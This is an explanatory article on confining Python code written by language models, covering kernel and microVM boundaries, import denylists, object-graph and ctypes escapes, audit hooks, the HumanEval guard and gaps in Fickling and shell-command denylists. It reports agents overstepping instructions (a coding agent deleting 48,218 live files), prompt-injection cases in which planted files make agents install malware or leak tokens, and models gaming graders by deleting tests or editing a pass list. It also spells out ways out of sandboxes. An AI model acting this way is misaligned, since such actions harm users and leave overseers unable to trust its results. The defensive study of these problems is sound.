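# Running Python written by language models: isolation, import denylists and capability-based designs

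## Why code written by a language model is treated as untrusted

A language model is a program, trained on text, that produces text in reply to a request. That text can be a working computer program, and many products now depend on this. For example, a user asks a question about a spreadsheet, the model writes a few lines of Python, and the product runs them at once and shows the answer. Usually nobody reads the code first. Running a program without any reason to trust its author is an old problem in computer security. The usual remedy is a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can read, change, contact or use up. The machine that runs the sandbox, with its files and credentials, is the *host*.

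Data-analysis assistants are the most familiar setting in which model-written code runs. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes ChatGPT's Data Analyst, formerly Code Interpreter, which runs Python on OpenAI's side in a container (a group of processes with a restricted view of the host). Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel* notes that OpenAI also restricts direct outbound connections from that environment. Coding agents read a project, edit its files and run commands repeatedly until the task looks finished, often on a developer's own machine. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), observes that many deployments ask for little or no human confirmation of each action.

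Researchers also run such code to grade it. A test harness runs a model's answer to a programming problem against a set of tests and records a score. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) reports anecdotally that some researchers do this on personal laptops with few or no protections. Reinforcement-learning environments for coding work in much the same way, but they also use the score to train the model, which makes it more likely to write whatever scored well.

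### How the code does harm

Code written by a language model can do damage through an ordinary mistake, without any attacker. In September 2026 a story spread about a developer who had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make eleven repairs to software for analysing stock options. The developer had told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went well. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, and the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the script used Python and had a safeguard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer. The safeguard did not apply to junctions.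 In 103 seconds the script deleted 55,550 files, 48,218 of them live, along with the local history that the developer might have used to restore the rest.

The developer reported these numbers in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss. He adds that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's Linux layer. The mechanism is plausible whatever the exact count. A sandbox rule that resolved each path to its real location and allowed deletions only inside the test copy would have stopped the script at the first junction.

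It is harder to say how often agents overstep on harmless tasks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 scenarios in which a reasonable request sits next to something the agent should leave alone, such as a request to tidy a folder that also holds the only copy of some production credentials. Over about 7,500 runs, agents in three permissive tools exceeded their authority in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2 to 4.5% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. *SNARE* (2026) found overstepping in 19.51% of harmless tasks, over 10,000 runs. These figures are not rates for everyday work, because both projects designed their scenarios to bring out the behaviour. The comparison between tools is more informative, since the rate for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending only on the program around it.

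Qu and colleagues also found that Claude Code never overstepped on the paired scenarios when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17.1% of them without that passage. Telling a model its limits therefore helps, at least when nothing else in its input encourages it to exceed them.

One reason to distrust code written by a language model is prompt injection, in which the model takes text, typically in a document or web page, as an instruction. PandasAI is a Python library that lets people question their data in plain language. A model turns the question into Python or SQL (the usual language for querying databases), and the library runs the result. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) reports that anyone with access to the chat prompt could run code of their choosing inside the PandasAI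 process, which may also hold a database connection. The library had import restrictions and lists of permitted items, but researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA got past both. The mistake was to trust code because the product's own model had generated it. SinaptikAI, the developer, responded by adding a choice of security settings and a separate sandbox. The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2024-12366.

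In that case the attacker typed into the chat, but a file can carry the same attack to someone else's agent. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the firm Forever Security found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. The file resembled routine engineering guidelines but included an instruction for OpenAI's Codex agent to install a malicious package. Codex did so in more than 90% of the firm's tests. The researchers also wrote a different file for Claude Code, which succeeded about half the time in getting the agent to send its requests, including its login token, to their server. These percentages should be treated with some caution because Forever Security ran the tests itself and sells protection against such attacks. The file on the customer's computer is better evidence that someone is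 trying this outside the laboratory, although nobody knows how it got there.

Finally, a model can reach its goal in a way nobody intended, for instance by deleting or skipping the tests its code fails. The grading instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) explicitly list this shortcut.

A server cannot reliably tell which of these origins a script has. Most scripts are harmless, but the protection has to work without knowing which ones are. The threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to control, therefore assumes that the attacker may have chosen every line of the Python, perhaps through text that the model read. It does not assume that the attacker already controls the program that launches the script or the operating system underneath. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, says such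 code ["must be treated as untrusted output"](NVIDIA).

Making a model behave well and confining its code are separate tasks. Rashidi argues that even a well-aligned model can run a dangerous command if nothing around it prevents that, while an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the system blocks the resulting action. The organisers of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, made a similar distinction when they added a category for coding agents. According to Rashidi, an entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, and talking a model into saying something did not count. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the three target products.

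### The sales-file example

Suppose a customer uploads a sales file to a company's reporting service and asks for revenue by month and region. A language model writes a short script that uses pandas, a Python library for tables of data, to add up the orders and write a summary. Nobody at the company sees the script, and the service runs it on a server that also holds the company's database password and every other customer's files.

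A *process* is a running program together with its own memory. The *kernel* is the core of the operating system and controls files, processes, memory and the network. When the script opens the sales file, its process makes a *system call*, a request to the kernel, and the kernel checks whether the account running the process may read that file. The check does not depend on which customer asked the question or why the script is opening the file.

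If the service simply starts the script under its own account, the script can therefore open whatever the service can open. Power that a program has merely because of the account or process it runs in is *ambient authority*. Coding agents have the same problem on a larger scale, since, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns, they run command-line tools with all the permissions of the user. The pandas script needs to read one file and write another, and it needs Python and its libraries. Everything beyond that is excess, and the excess covers most of what the company would want to protect:

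- The host's own files, including the service's program code, which a script could alter so that the damage outlasts the run.
- Credentials. The database password may sit in an environment variable, a named value that a process normally passes on to any process it starts.
- Other customers' data, which in this example lies in neighbouring folders.
- The network, over which a script could send data out or reach other machines, as agents did in several incidents in 2026.
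- Computing resources. An endless loop or a runaway file can stop the service for everyone without any secret leaking.
- The program that judges the result. In a test harness this is the grader; here it is whatever code checks the summary before the customer sees it. If the script can change that code, a passing result means nothing.

*SandboxEval*, by Rabin and colleagues, provides 51 small tests that a team can run inside an environment to check what untrusted code could do there. Nineteen try to gather information about the system and its files, 17 try to change the filesystem, eight attempt outside communication, and seven try something plainly dangerous, such as filling the disk or shutting the machine down. Some of these actions are harmless even if they succeed, since a script may need to know the time zone, for example. When the team ran the suite on Dyff, a platform for assessing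 AI models, most of the protections held, but the tests found exposed environment variables that needed a closer look because such variables may contain secrets such as a database password.

No sandbox checks the arithmetic. If the script counts refunds as sales, the summary will be wrong and the boundary will have worked perfectly.

### Four places for the boundary

A *trust boundary* is the line at which a system must check requests because it does not trust what is on the other side. The unprotected version of the service has no such line between the script and the company's data. The company could draw one in four places. To see how each would work, suppose the script tries to read another customer's file.

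The earliest check is on the source text, before anything runs. A checker scans the script and rejects it if it contains a forbidden name or import. This takes almost no computation. However, the checker examines only the text, and the script may assemble the other customer's file path while it runs, so the path appears nowhere in the source.

The company could instead put the boundary inside the interpreter, the program that runs Python code (the standard one is CPython, written in C). For example, the service might replace Python's file-opening function with a version that accepts only the sales file. The new function checks the actual path when the script tries to open a file. But this is an *in-process restriction*, meaning that the rule is Python code in the same process and memory as the script it restricts. The script can bypass the check if it finds the original function or another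 way to open a file.

When the kernel enforces the restrictions, the script can tamper with its own interpreter but still has to make a system call to get the file. The service runs the script in a separate process with fewer rights, so the kernel denies the call. Containers work at this level. The kernel itself remains exposed. It is a very large program that the script shares with everything else on the server, and a flaw in it can give the script access to the whole host.

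The last option puts a separate kernel between the script and the host. Google's gVisor uses a program that handles the script's system calls in place of the host's kernel. A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, designed to start quickly and run one workload. The other customer's file is absent from the inner system unless the service has shared that folder with it. An attacker who defeats the inner kernel still needs a way through the outer layer, but this design adds start-up time and upkeep for the company.

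WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, fits the scheme less well. It can run the whole Python interpreter inside another virtual machine within an ordinary process, so the isolation boundary is outside Python but above the kernel.

Wherever the company draws the line, it must choose between a *denylist* and an *allowlist*. A denylist, or blocklist, forbids what it names and permits everything else. An allowlist does the reverse. If an allowlist omits something a legitimate script needs, the script breaks and somebody complains, but an omission from a denylist goes unnoticed until a script uses it. For example, a denylist that bans Python's usual file and operating-system modules may leave out ctypes, a standard module that calls C functions and reads and writes process memory directly. An instruction in the prompt is weaker than either kind of list. The course page *Sandboxing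 Agent Code* says that telling an agent not to use the network is not a sandbox policy, because the platform has to enforce the rule even when the model is confused or its input is malicious.

As a rough guide, the same page recommends containers for ordinary, disposable data tasks and microVMs or full virtual machines for untrusted code from many users. It also distinguishes a script that transforms a supplied CSV file (a plain-text table) from code that installs packages or can reach credentials. The sales-file service has features of both categories. Its task is very simple, which favors a container, but many customers share the server, any of them can upload a file with hidden instructions, and the service's account can reach the password. Moving the password and the other customers' files out of the script's reach would remove much of the risk, whichever boundary the company picks.

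## How Python code reaches the operating system and what import checks miss

The script in the sales-file example begins with `import pandas`. Most attempts to confine Python from the inside focus on import lines, because modules supply nearly all the functions a script would need to delete a folder or open a network connection. To reach a file or a network, Python code has to call a function that leads to C code, which makes the system call. A few of these functions need no import, such as `open`, which is a *built-in*, one of the functions available to every Python program from the start.

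### What happens when a script imports pandas

An import statement searches for a module and then binds the result to a name in the script, according to *The import system* in the Python documentation. To search, Python calls the built-in function `__import__` with the module's name as text.

When a script imports a module, Python first looks in `sys.modules`, a table of modules the process has already imported. If the module is there, the script gets the existing copy. If its entry is `None`, the import fails. If there is no entry, Python tries a series of *finders*. The three default finders search the modules built into the interpreter, the "frozen" modules (compiled code stored inside the interpreter's program file), and a list of folders and zip files. The finder that recognises the name returns a description of the module, including the *loader* that will load it.

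Python then creates an empty module, puts it in the table and has the loader run the module's code, which fills it with functions. That code imports more modules. Pandas imports NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, and together they import many standard modules, each with its own entry in the table. Those entries stay even if the import that caused them later fails. Python also attaches each submodule to its parent package, so a script that has the package can reach the submodule with a dot and no import statement.

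Much of NumPy and pandas is compiled machine code. The loader has the operating system place this code, which is stored in files called shared libraries, in the memory of the Python process. When the script later reads the sales file, the request passes from Python code to C code, then to the system's C library, then to the kernel. The kernel can identify the process that made the request, but it has no record of which module the request came from or whether the script imported that module.

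A loaded module is an ordinary Python object. Code can keep it in a variable or pass it to a function, and any code with a reference to it can use everything inside. Importing is only one way to get a reference, so a script can get the module another way even when an import check works as designed.

### Scanning, replacing and deleting

The simplest check examines the script before it runs. A crude version searches the text for phrases such as "import os", so it flags comments that contain them and misses imports with unusual spacing. A better version parses the script into a syntax tree, the structured form that Python produces before compiling a program, and searches it for forbidden imports and calls. Neither version catches a module name that the script builds as it runs, or reads from a cell of the customer's spreadsheet, and then passes to a function that imports by name.

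A stricter scanner could also forbid those functions, but its developers would have to know all of them, and many standard library functions import or compile code as part of some other job. The blocklist in Fickling, a scanner for files of saved Python objects, omitted ctypes, importlib and three other dangerous modules until January 2026, according to OSV's *Fickling has Static Analysis Bypass via Incomplete Dangerous Module Blocklist* (2026).

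The service can replace `__import__` with a function that checks the requested name against the denylist at the moment of import, then refuses or continues. The script has finished assembling the name by then, so disguising it no longer helps. However, according to the Python documentation, other ways of importing, including the recommended function for importing by name, may bypass `__import__`. The service could instead add its own finder at the front of Python's list of finders, which catches those routes too. But Python checks `sys.modules` before it calls any finder, so it never calls the new one for a module that some library has already loaded.

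A third approach is to remove dangerous modules and built-ins before the script starts, with no inspection while it runs. Deleting a module's entry from `sys.modules` achieves little, because the next import loads the module again. Storing `None` there does stop an ordinary import statement, but the script can also write to `sys.modules`, and libraries that loaded the module earlier still have it. Deleting a built-in such as `open` removes only the name. The function stays in memory as long as anything else refers to it, and much of the standard library does.

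### The object graph

Hidden functions are easy to find again because Python lets programs examine themselves. Debuggers and testing tools depend on this. The *object graph* is the web of references that Python code can follow from a value to its class, functions and modules.

A Python script can get from the number 1 to classes in modules it never imported in a few steps. The number has a reference to its class, the class has a reference to its parent, and the common ancestor of all Python classes can list the classes derived from it. A function written in Python also keeps a reference to the global names of the module that defined it, including whatever that module imported. If a pandas module has imported os, the script can reach os through the functions defined in that module.

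A script can also reach the code that launched it by causing an error on purpose. When an error occurs, Python builds a traceback, a record of the function calls in progress. Each call in the record has a *frame*, which holds its variables and a link to the frame of the function that called it. The script can follow these links from its own frames to those of the launching code.

healeycodes' *Running Untrusted Python Code* gives a short demonstration in which all the built-ins are gone at the start. The script uses the class tree to find a class of error, triggers an error, and recovers the full set of built-ins from a frame. The post's author took this as a reason to enforce the limits through the kernel. A developer's note by mavdol (2026), in *Sandboxing Untrusted Python*, gives the same explanation for the failure of earlier attempts. Its author is building a WebAssembly alternative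 and has an interest in the conclusion, but the mechanism is easy to verify.

Attribute filters are meant to block these paths. An attribute is whatever follows a dot in Python, and many of the attributes that lead through the object graph have names that begin and end with two underscores. A filter can reject such names in the syntax tree before the script runs, but this misses names that the script assembles as text, including those inside formatting templates, which can look up attributes themselves. A filter can also work while the script runs, by replacing the function that looks up attributes by name, but it then misses lookups that the interpreter's C code makes directly.

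The rule about underscores is also too narrow, because the attributes that lead from tracebacks to frames have no double underscores in their names. Stinner (2013), who had spent three years on an in-process sandbox, reports in *The pysandbox project is broken* that he had to block three of these attributes individually after a security challenge. Other paths look like ordinary attribute access. The pandas module that handles files imports os under its usual name, so code can reach os as an attribute of that module.

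Contestants in the same challenge also found a way to read files through `compile`, Python's built-in function for turning source text into code. They made it report a syntax error in a file of their choice, and the error message displayed the offending line, which let them read the file line by line. Stinner regarded this as proof that a sandbox inside CPython could not work, since blocking the functions that open files was of little use if unrelated functions could reveal the files' contents. He fixed both problems but observed that each round of restrictions made ordinary Python harder to write in the sandbox, which already prevented code from deleting an item from a dictionary, Python's standard table of keys and values.

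### Audit hooks

Python 3.8 introduced *audit hooks*, a lower-level check proposed in *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018). The interpreter calls these functions just before events such as importing a module, compiling text, opening a file, contacting a network address or using ctypes. A hook receives the event's name and some details, such as the file's path. It can log the event, raise an error to stop the operation, or end the process.

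Audit hooks improve on checking names because most audit events are raised deep inside the interpreter. The hook receives the path whether the script got `open` in the usual way or found it in the object graph. Dower's benchmarks showed no significant slowdown when no hook was installed.

Hooks miss some activity because they run only where somebody has put an event. Dower notes that explicit calls to `exec`, which runs code supplied as text or in compiled form, produce an event, but normal function calls and insertions into `sys.modules` do not. In CPython, the import event occurs only when Python has to search for a module, so importing one that is already loaded produces no event. When a compiled extension opens a file through the C library instead of Python's own file functions, there is no file event either.

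In a section on why the proposal is not a sandbox, Dower writes that people had tried to sandbox CPython many times and that "each past attempt has failed". He explains that the restricted code must not use certain functions that Python itself needs. For example, Python can't import modules from source without the ability to compile text, but if that ability is left in place for imports, the script has too many indirect ways to reach it. Dower wanted hooks mainly for detection, because blocking an attacker early tends to push them towards a method that is harder to detect. He accepted, however, that hooks can safely stop an operation and so provide some sandboxing.

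Stinner, posting on Python's issue tracker as vstinner (2021), described a hacking contest that had used audit hooks beyond their intended purpose, to build a sandbox for contestants to escape from. Python's security team then received several reports about the escapes, as if they were flaws in Python. Heimes (2021) agreed that the documentation should say explicitly that hooks are for auditing, and added that they may not run late in the interpreter's shutdown.

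*Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* adds a warning to Python's documentation that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python. According to the warning, security-sensitive hooks must, at a minimum, come from C code that runs before Python starts. No Python function can uninstall either kind of hook, but a hook written in Python and any list it consults are Python objects, which the script may be able to find and alter. The warning also singles out modules that allow arbitrary changes to memory, such as ctypes.

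### Why ctypes defeats rules written in Python

The ctypes module lets a Python program call a C library without anyone having to write or compile C. A laboratory might use it to control an instrument whose manufacturer supplies only a C library. The program names the library, looks up a function and calls it, and ctypes converts the values passed to the function into their C equivalents. Because C functions often return the address of data rather than the data itself, ctypes can also read and write memory at a given address. The Python documentation's *ctypes* page warns that the module bypasses Python's safety mechanisms and allows a program to run arbitrary native code, meaning machine code that the processor runs directly.

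A harmless example in the ctypes documentation shows that code called through ctypes can bypass Python's own objects. Python programs print to an object called `sys.stdout`, and a test harness can capture what they print by replacing that object. The C library's own printing function, called through ctypes, still writes to the real output of the process because it doesn't use `sys.stdout`.

Security checks written in Python have the same weakness. If the service has replaced `open` with a function that accepts only the sales file, a script with ctypes can bypass the replacement by calling the C library's file functions. The script can also change the process's memory, which holds the denylist, the substitute import function and the record of installed hooks. No rule that exists only as data in that memory can constrain such a script, however carefully the rule is written.

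ctypes gives the script no new rights outside the process. If the account running the script has no permission to read the company's password file, the kernel will refuse a request made through ctypes just as it refuses one made through `open`. So ctypes is very damaging to restrictions enforced inside the process, but it matters much less when the boundary is in the kernel or beyond it.

Blocking `ctypes` is still sensible where the script's libraries can do without it, and the documentation describes the module as optional. Deleting it from the installation is better than adding it to a denylist, partly because `ctypes` wraps a compiled module, `_ctypes`, which the denylist may well omit. An audit hook added from C can also stop `ctypes` early, since loading a library and looking up a function both produce events. The sales-file service cannot delete the module, because pandas has imported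 `ctypes` since version 1.5 and fails to load without it.

Even if a service can remove ctypes, other native code remains in the process. The third-party package cffi does much the same job as ctypes, and any compiled extension can do whatever its C code does. NumPy, for example, has a documented function that rearranges the view of an array and, with the wrong arguments, can address memory outside it. The sales-file script needs NumPy, so the service cannot remove it.

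Even a Python installation with no extensions has bugs. Stinner complained that there were too many ways to crash the interpreter using common types and functions. Some crashes are only a nuisance, but others occur because the interpreter read or wrote the wrong part of memory, and an attacker who can control such an error may gain almost as much power as ctypes provides. Stinner also lists hand-made bytecode, the compiled form of a Python program, among the methods people used against him. CPython generally runs bytecode without checking that a compiler could have produced it.

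An in-process restriction therefore depends on the whole interpreter having no exploitable memory errors. Stinner counted more than 126,000 lines of C in the two main source directories of Python 3.4, and Pandas and NumPy add much more.

### The HumanEval guard

The developers of OpenAI's HumanEval used an in-process guard and explained how little they expected of it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to measure Codex, an early model for writing code. The model completes a function, and a harness runs the result against an average of 7.7 tests. The sample commands in OpenAI's *human eval* generate 200 answers to each problem, which makes 32,800 programs, too many for anyone to read before running them.

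For each answer, the harness starts a new process, moves to a temporary folder, sets a time limit and calls a function named `reliability_guard`. In a copy of the file on Hugging Face, this function replaces 26 functions in the os module with `None`, including those that delete and rename files, change permissions, and start or kill processes. It does the same to three functions in shutil, a module for copying and deleting whole folders, and to the part of subprocess that launches other programs. It also disables the built-ins `exit`, `quit` and `help`, and sets the `sys.modules` entries for five modules to `None`, including psutil (which reports on running processes) and resource (which sets limits on memory and processor time). The function can also set a memory limit, which is stronger than the other restrictions because the kernel enforces it.

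The guard still leaves `open`, ctypes and the modules for network access available. Many of the os functions also come from a lower-level C module that keeps its own references to them. The harness needs three of the disabled functions to delete the temporary folder afterwards, so it saves them in variables before calling the guard and restores them at the end. While the model's code runs, those variables are in a frame of the same process, as is the list to which the harness adds the word "passed". A program could therefore get a good score by changing that list, without escaping to the host.

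According to its description, the guard is meant to stop generated code from interfering with the test, for example by deleting files or by starting copies of itself until the machine stalls. It is useful against such accidents, but the description also warns that the function is "NOT a security sandbox" and that nobody should blindly run untrusted code outside one. OpenAI also disabled the line that runs the model's code, so that users would have to find it and read the warning before enabling it, but the line is already enabled in the Hugging Face copy.

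According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI relied on a boundary outside Python for its own experiments. It ran the programs in gVisor, which sits between a program and the host's kernel. Firewall rules blocked all network connections except those needed to control the experiment. These measures were meant to keep the programs from changing the host, remaining on it after the run, reading sensitive resources or sending data out.

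Later harnesses differ in how much of this they provide. Hugging Face's *code eval* leaves sandboxing to the user and does not run until they set an environment variable to confirm that they have read a warning. According to the warning, overt malice is highly unlikely, but a model may still act destructively through a lack of capability or alignment. EvalScope, an evaluation framework, requires a sandbox for HumanEval and specifies a container image, the set of files from which a container starts. Inspect Evals' *HumanEval* likewise presents the benchmark as a demonstration of sandboxing untrusted model code. A grading script for several programming languages, hosted at Imperial College London, still calls the older guard before running Python.

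Training systems face the same problem at a much larger scale. *Code-A1* (2026) trains one model to write code and another to write tests for it. It sends the code and tests to a separate service called Sandbox Fusion and reads the results from the service's output. For evaluation, it runs many candidate programs one after another in the same context, which saves time. This may be safe for the host, but the service boundary doesn't stop one candidate from affecting the grading of the next.

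How well a container isolates code also depends on its settings. Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76% of containers running in Docker, the most familiar container software, had elevated privileges. Readers can therefore learn very little about what the code inside may do from the name of a harness's Docker image.

Willison points out in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* that OpenAI's bug bounty rules exclude running code inside the Code Interpreter sandbox, because this is an intended feature. Anyone claiming a reward has to show that the code ran outside the sandbox.

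### A five-name denylist for the sales-file script

Suppose the reporting service forbids five modules: os, shutil, subprocess, socket and ctypes. This is a reasonable list, since it covers most of what the company fears. The model's script imports only pandas, so it passes the check. Once the script has imported pandas, at least three of the five forbidden modules are loaded in its process, and ordinary pandas functions can load the others.

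| Forbidden module | What it offers | When it enters the process |
|---|---|---|
| os | Files, processes and environment variables | During Python's normal start-up, before the script runs |
| shutil | Copying and deleting whole folders | With pandas, which uses standard modules for zip and tar archives that depend on it |
| ctypes | C functions and process memory | With pandas, which imports it directly |
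| subprocess | Starting other programs | At the latest when the script uses a pandas clipboard function |
| socket | Network connections | At the latest when the script has pandas read a file from a web address |

The details vary with the versions of Python, pandas and NumPy. A team can see which modules its own installation loads by importing pandas and printing the names in `sys.modules`.

The service now has to choose when to start checking imports. If it replaces `__import__` before loading pandas and applies the denylist to all code, pandas fails when it tries to import os. If it waits until pandas has loaded, os, shutil and ctypes are already in memory, and the script can look for them in the object graph. Exempting imports that come from library code would let pandas work normally, but pandas could then also import subprocess and socket whenever the script called the right pandas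 function.

A script may not need any of the five. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) describes a very similar feature in LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data. A user asks a question about a table, the model writes a line of Python, and the function `safe_eval` runs it with pandas and NumPy available. To attack this feature, HiddenLayer prompted the model to write a line that loaded a *pickle* from a web address. A pickle is a file of saved Python objects, and loading one can run code its creator chose.

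A longer list of forbidden modules would not have helped, because the line used a function from pandas, which the feature needed. An audit hook might have caught it, since Python raises an audit event when a pickle looks up a class or function by name. Otherwise, the developers would have to block access to the pickle-reading function or run the line in an environment where arbitrary code could do little harm.

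## The record of import and command denylists

HiddenLayer's attack used pandas to load pickles, which are files of saved objects. Machine-learning developers often share trained models as pickles, so people regularly load pickles made by strangers. Import checkers exist for these files too. One of them, Fickling, which the security firm Trail of Bits released in 2021, has an unusually well-documented history.

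Fickling scans pickle files and does not confine programs written by a language model, but its check works in the same way as an import check on a script. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) explains that a pickle is itself a small program, run by a simple interpreter inside Python. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but it has one instruction that imports something and another that calls a function. Fickling translates these instructions into ordinary Python without running them and compares the name of each imported module with a list. A list of forbidden imports for model-written scripts has to account for the same standard library.

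Denylisting imports is, if anything, easier in Fickling than in a tool that checks full Python scripts, because a pickle allows fewer ways to disguise an import. A separate Fickling rule flags modules from outside the standard library, so the denylist only has to cover a few hundred modules that Python's developers publish and document.

### Sixteen missing modules

Judging from the code that OSV reproduces, the list had nine names before December 2025. Three were spellings of the module that holds Python's built-in functions. The others were os, posix and nt (the lower-level modules behind os on Unix and Windows), subprocess, sys and socket.

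In December 2025, two vulnerability records, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-184*, reported that Fickling's denylist omitted the modules pty, marshal and types. The pty module can start another program, and marshal and types can together turn stored bytes into a working function. Fickling rated files that used pty "likely safe", its most favourable rating. Version 0.1.6 added all three modules to the denylist.

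The January 2026 reports covered ctypes, importlib, runpy, code and multiprocessing. Leaving importlib off the list was a particular problem because it can import any other module by name, including the ones on the list. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1373* (2026) reports that Fickling rated a file using runpy, which runs Python files, as "suspicious" under a different rule, because the file called a function and ignored the result. A company that rejected only files with the worst rating would still have loaded it.

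Another January report shows why adding ctypes alone to the denylist would not have been enough. Python's documentation tool, pydoc, has a function that finds any object from its full name. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1369* (2026), a pickle could import pydoc and pass this function the name of a ctypes function as text, so Fickling detected an import of pydoc but not of ctypes. The pickle also used the result harmlessly, which avoided the rule about ignored results. Trail of Bits added both modules to the denylist, and version 0.1.7 included these January fixes.

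The same version fixed an error that adding entries to the list could not have prevented. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22612* (2026) explains that Fickling discarded some imports of built-in functions while translating the pickle, before the security check ran, so the check never received the module's name, even though the module was on the list.

In March the missing modules were uuid, \_osx\_support and \_aix\_support, which Trail of Bits added in version 0.1.9. GitLab's *GHSA-5hwf-rc88-82xm* (2026) reports that all three contain functions that run system commands using values an attacker can supply. Few people looking for dangerous modules would suspect uuid, which generates unique identifiers.

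In July another record listed \_posixsubprocess, site and atexit as missing from Fickling's denylist. The first is the C module that subprocess uses to start programs on Unix, so Fickling had blocked subprocess but not the lower-level module it relies on. NVD's *CVE-2026-14534* traces the problem to the same root cause as the omissions of pty, marshal, types and cProfile (a tool for timing programs). Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14534* (2026) credits the discovery to Christopher Aziz of Bombadil Systems and lists version 0.1.11 as unaffected. Trail of Bits' *fickling 0.1.11* (2026) dates that version to 6 May, so users who updated promptly had the fix about two months before the record was published.

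These reports name 16 modules missing from the list, which began with nine names. All 16 were part of Python before Trail of Bits released Fickling, so later additions to Python don't explain the omissions.

### An allowlist that checked nothing

Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes lists of dangerous imports as inherently limited, because an effective list would have to cover virtually every Python library. To show that existing scanners were easy to evade, the firm uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the site's scanners did not detect it.

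Trail of Bits instead built an allowlist by examining 3,000 pickles from popular Hugging Face repositories and including only the harmless imports. In the firm's own benchmark, the new scanner caught every malicious file and accepted 99% of the clean ones. The firm had made the malicious files by inserting payloads into clean files, but the choice of attacks matters less for an allowlist than for a denylist, because an allowlist rejects any import not on the list, whether or not anyone has thought of a way to abuse it.

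Fickling's general safety check also had an allowlist pass, meant to catch imports the denylist missed. OSV's *CVE-2026-14535* (2026) reports that up to version 0.1.11 this pass checked no imports. Fickling keeps a record of the imports it has reported so that it doesn't report the same one twice. An earlier pass wrote every import into that record, including those it had not flagged, and the allowlist pass then skipped them all as duplicates. Each pass worked correctly on its own, but a test that ran both on a file with an import missing from both lists, and expected a rejection, would have exposed the mistake.

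### Chen and Lin's survey of command denylists

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examines 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from GitHub projects that use terminal agents, which work by running shell commands. Such an agent usually rejects commands on a denylist, runs those on an allowlist, and refers everything else to the user or to another model. Chen and Lin cite a finding that users approve 93% of the requests they receive, so much of the protection depends on the denylist.

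One of the lists forbade six common commands from displaying .env files, where developers often keep passwords. It omitted `cp` and `diff`, which normally copy and compare files but can also display their contents. Chen and Lin also found a gap in a list of Anthropic's. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, and it sends these to a model for review even if the user's allowlist would permit them. The list included Python and the usual shells but left out AWK, a text-processing tool that can start a shell and is installed on practically every Linux machine. Chen and Lin reported the omission to Anthropic.

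To measure such gaps, they assumed that if a list blocks at least one command that performs an operation, its author wanted to prevent that operation. The list is *fragile* for that operation if the machine also has an unlisted command that performs it. For example, the fragility rate for deletion is the number of lists that block some but not all ways of deleting a file, divided by the number that block at least one.

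Their program, ShellSieve, searched for the missing commands on a standard Debian Linux installation. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the documentation for each command and asked which of seven file operations the command could perform, and with what arguments. It then ran each suggestion in a sandbox and checked the effect. For instance, to test whether a command could read a file, ShellSieve put a random token in the file and looked for the token in the command's output. If a suggestion failed, the model received the error message and could revise its answer up to five times. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so an attacker could easily afford the same search.

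Depending on the operation, 69.0 to 98.6% of the lists meant to block it omitted at least one command that can perform it. The table shows how many more commands a fragile list would need.

| Operation | Fewest missing commands | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
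| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

The denylists in the sample have about eight rules each. To block everything it was meant to block, a list would need 180 more commands on average, and up to 603. This average is lower than the one for reading alone because many of the lists were not meant to prevent reading.

ShellSieve ran the missing commands and observed their effects, so the gaps are real. There are probably more, because the model may have overlooked some commands and the search excluded combinations. The assumption about what the denylist writers intended is weaker, because someone who forbids the usual deletion command may only want to stop an agent from using it carelessly and may not care about the other 54. The fragility rate also treats a list with one gap the same as a list with 200, so it measures how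 often lists are complete rather than how often they help.

Chen and Lin attribute the gaps in denylists mainly to two causes. For most operations, less popular commands were more likely to be missing, which suggests that the lists' authors did not know about them. Commands that could perform several operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for single-operation commands. Chen and Lin infer that authors deliberately leave versatile commands available. That may be true, but a command that does more has more chances to get past a list, whatever the list's author intended.

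They reject a third explanation, that denylist authors miss commands because the dangerous use is hidden. Among commands whose short help page mentioned an operation, 40.1% were gaps, compared with 5.7% of the others. But this comparison doesn't settle the question, because a command whose help page mentions deleting files is also more likely to be able to delete them.

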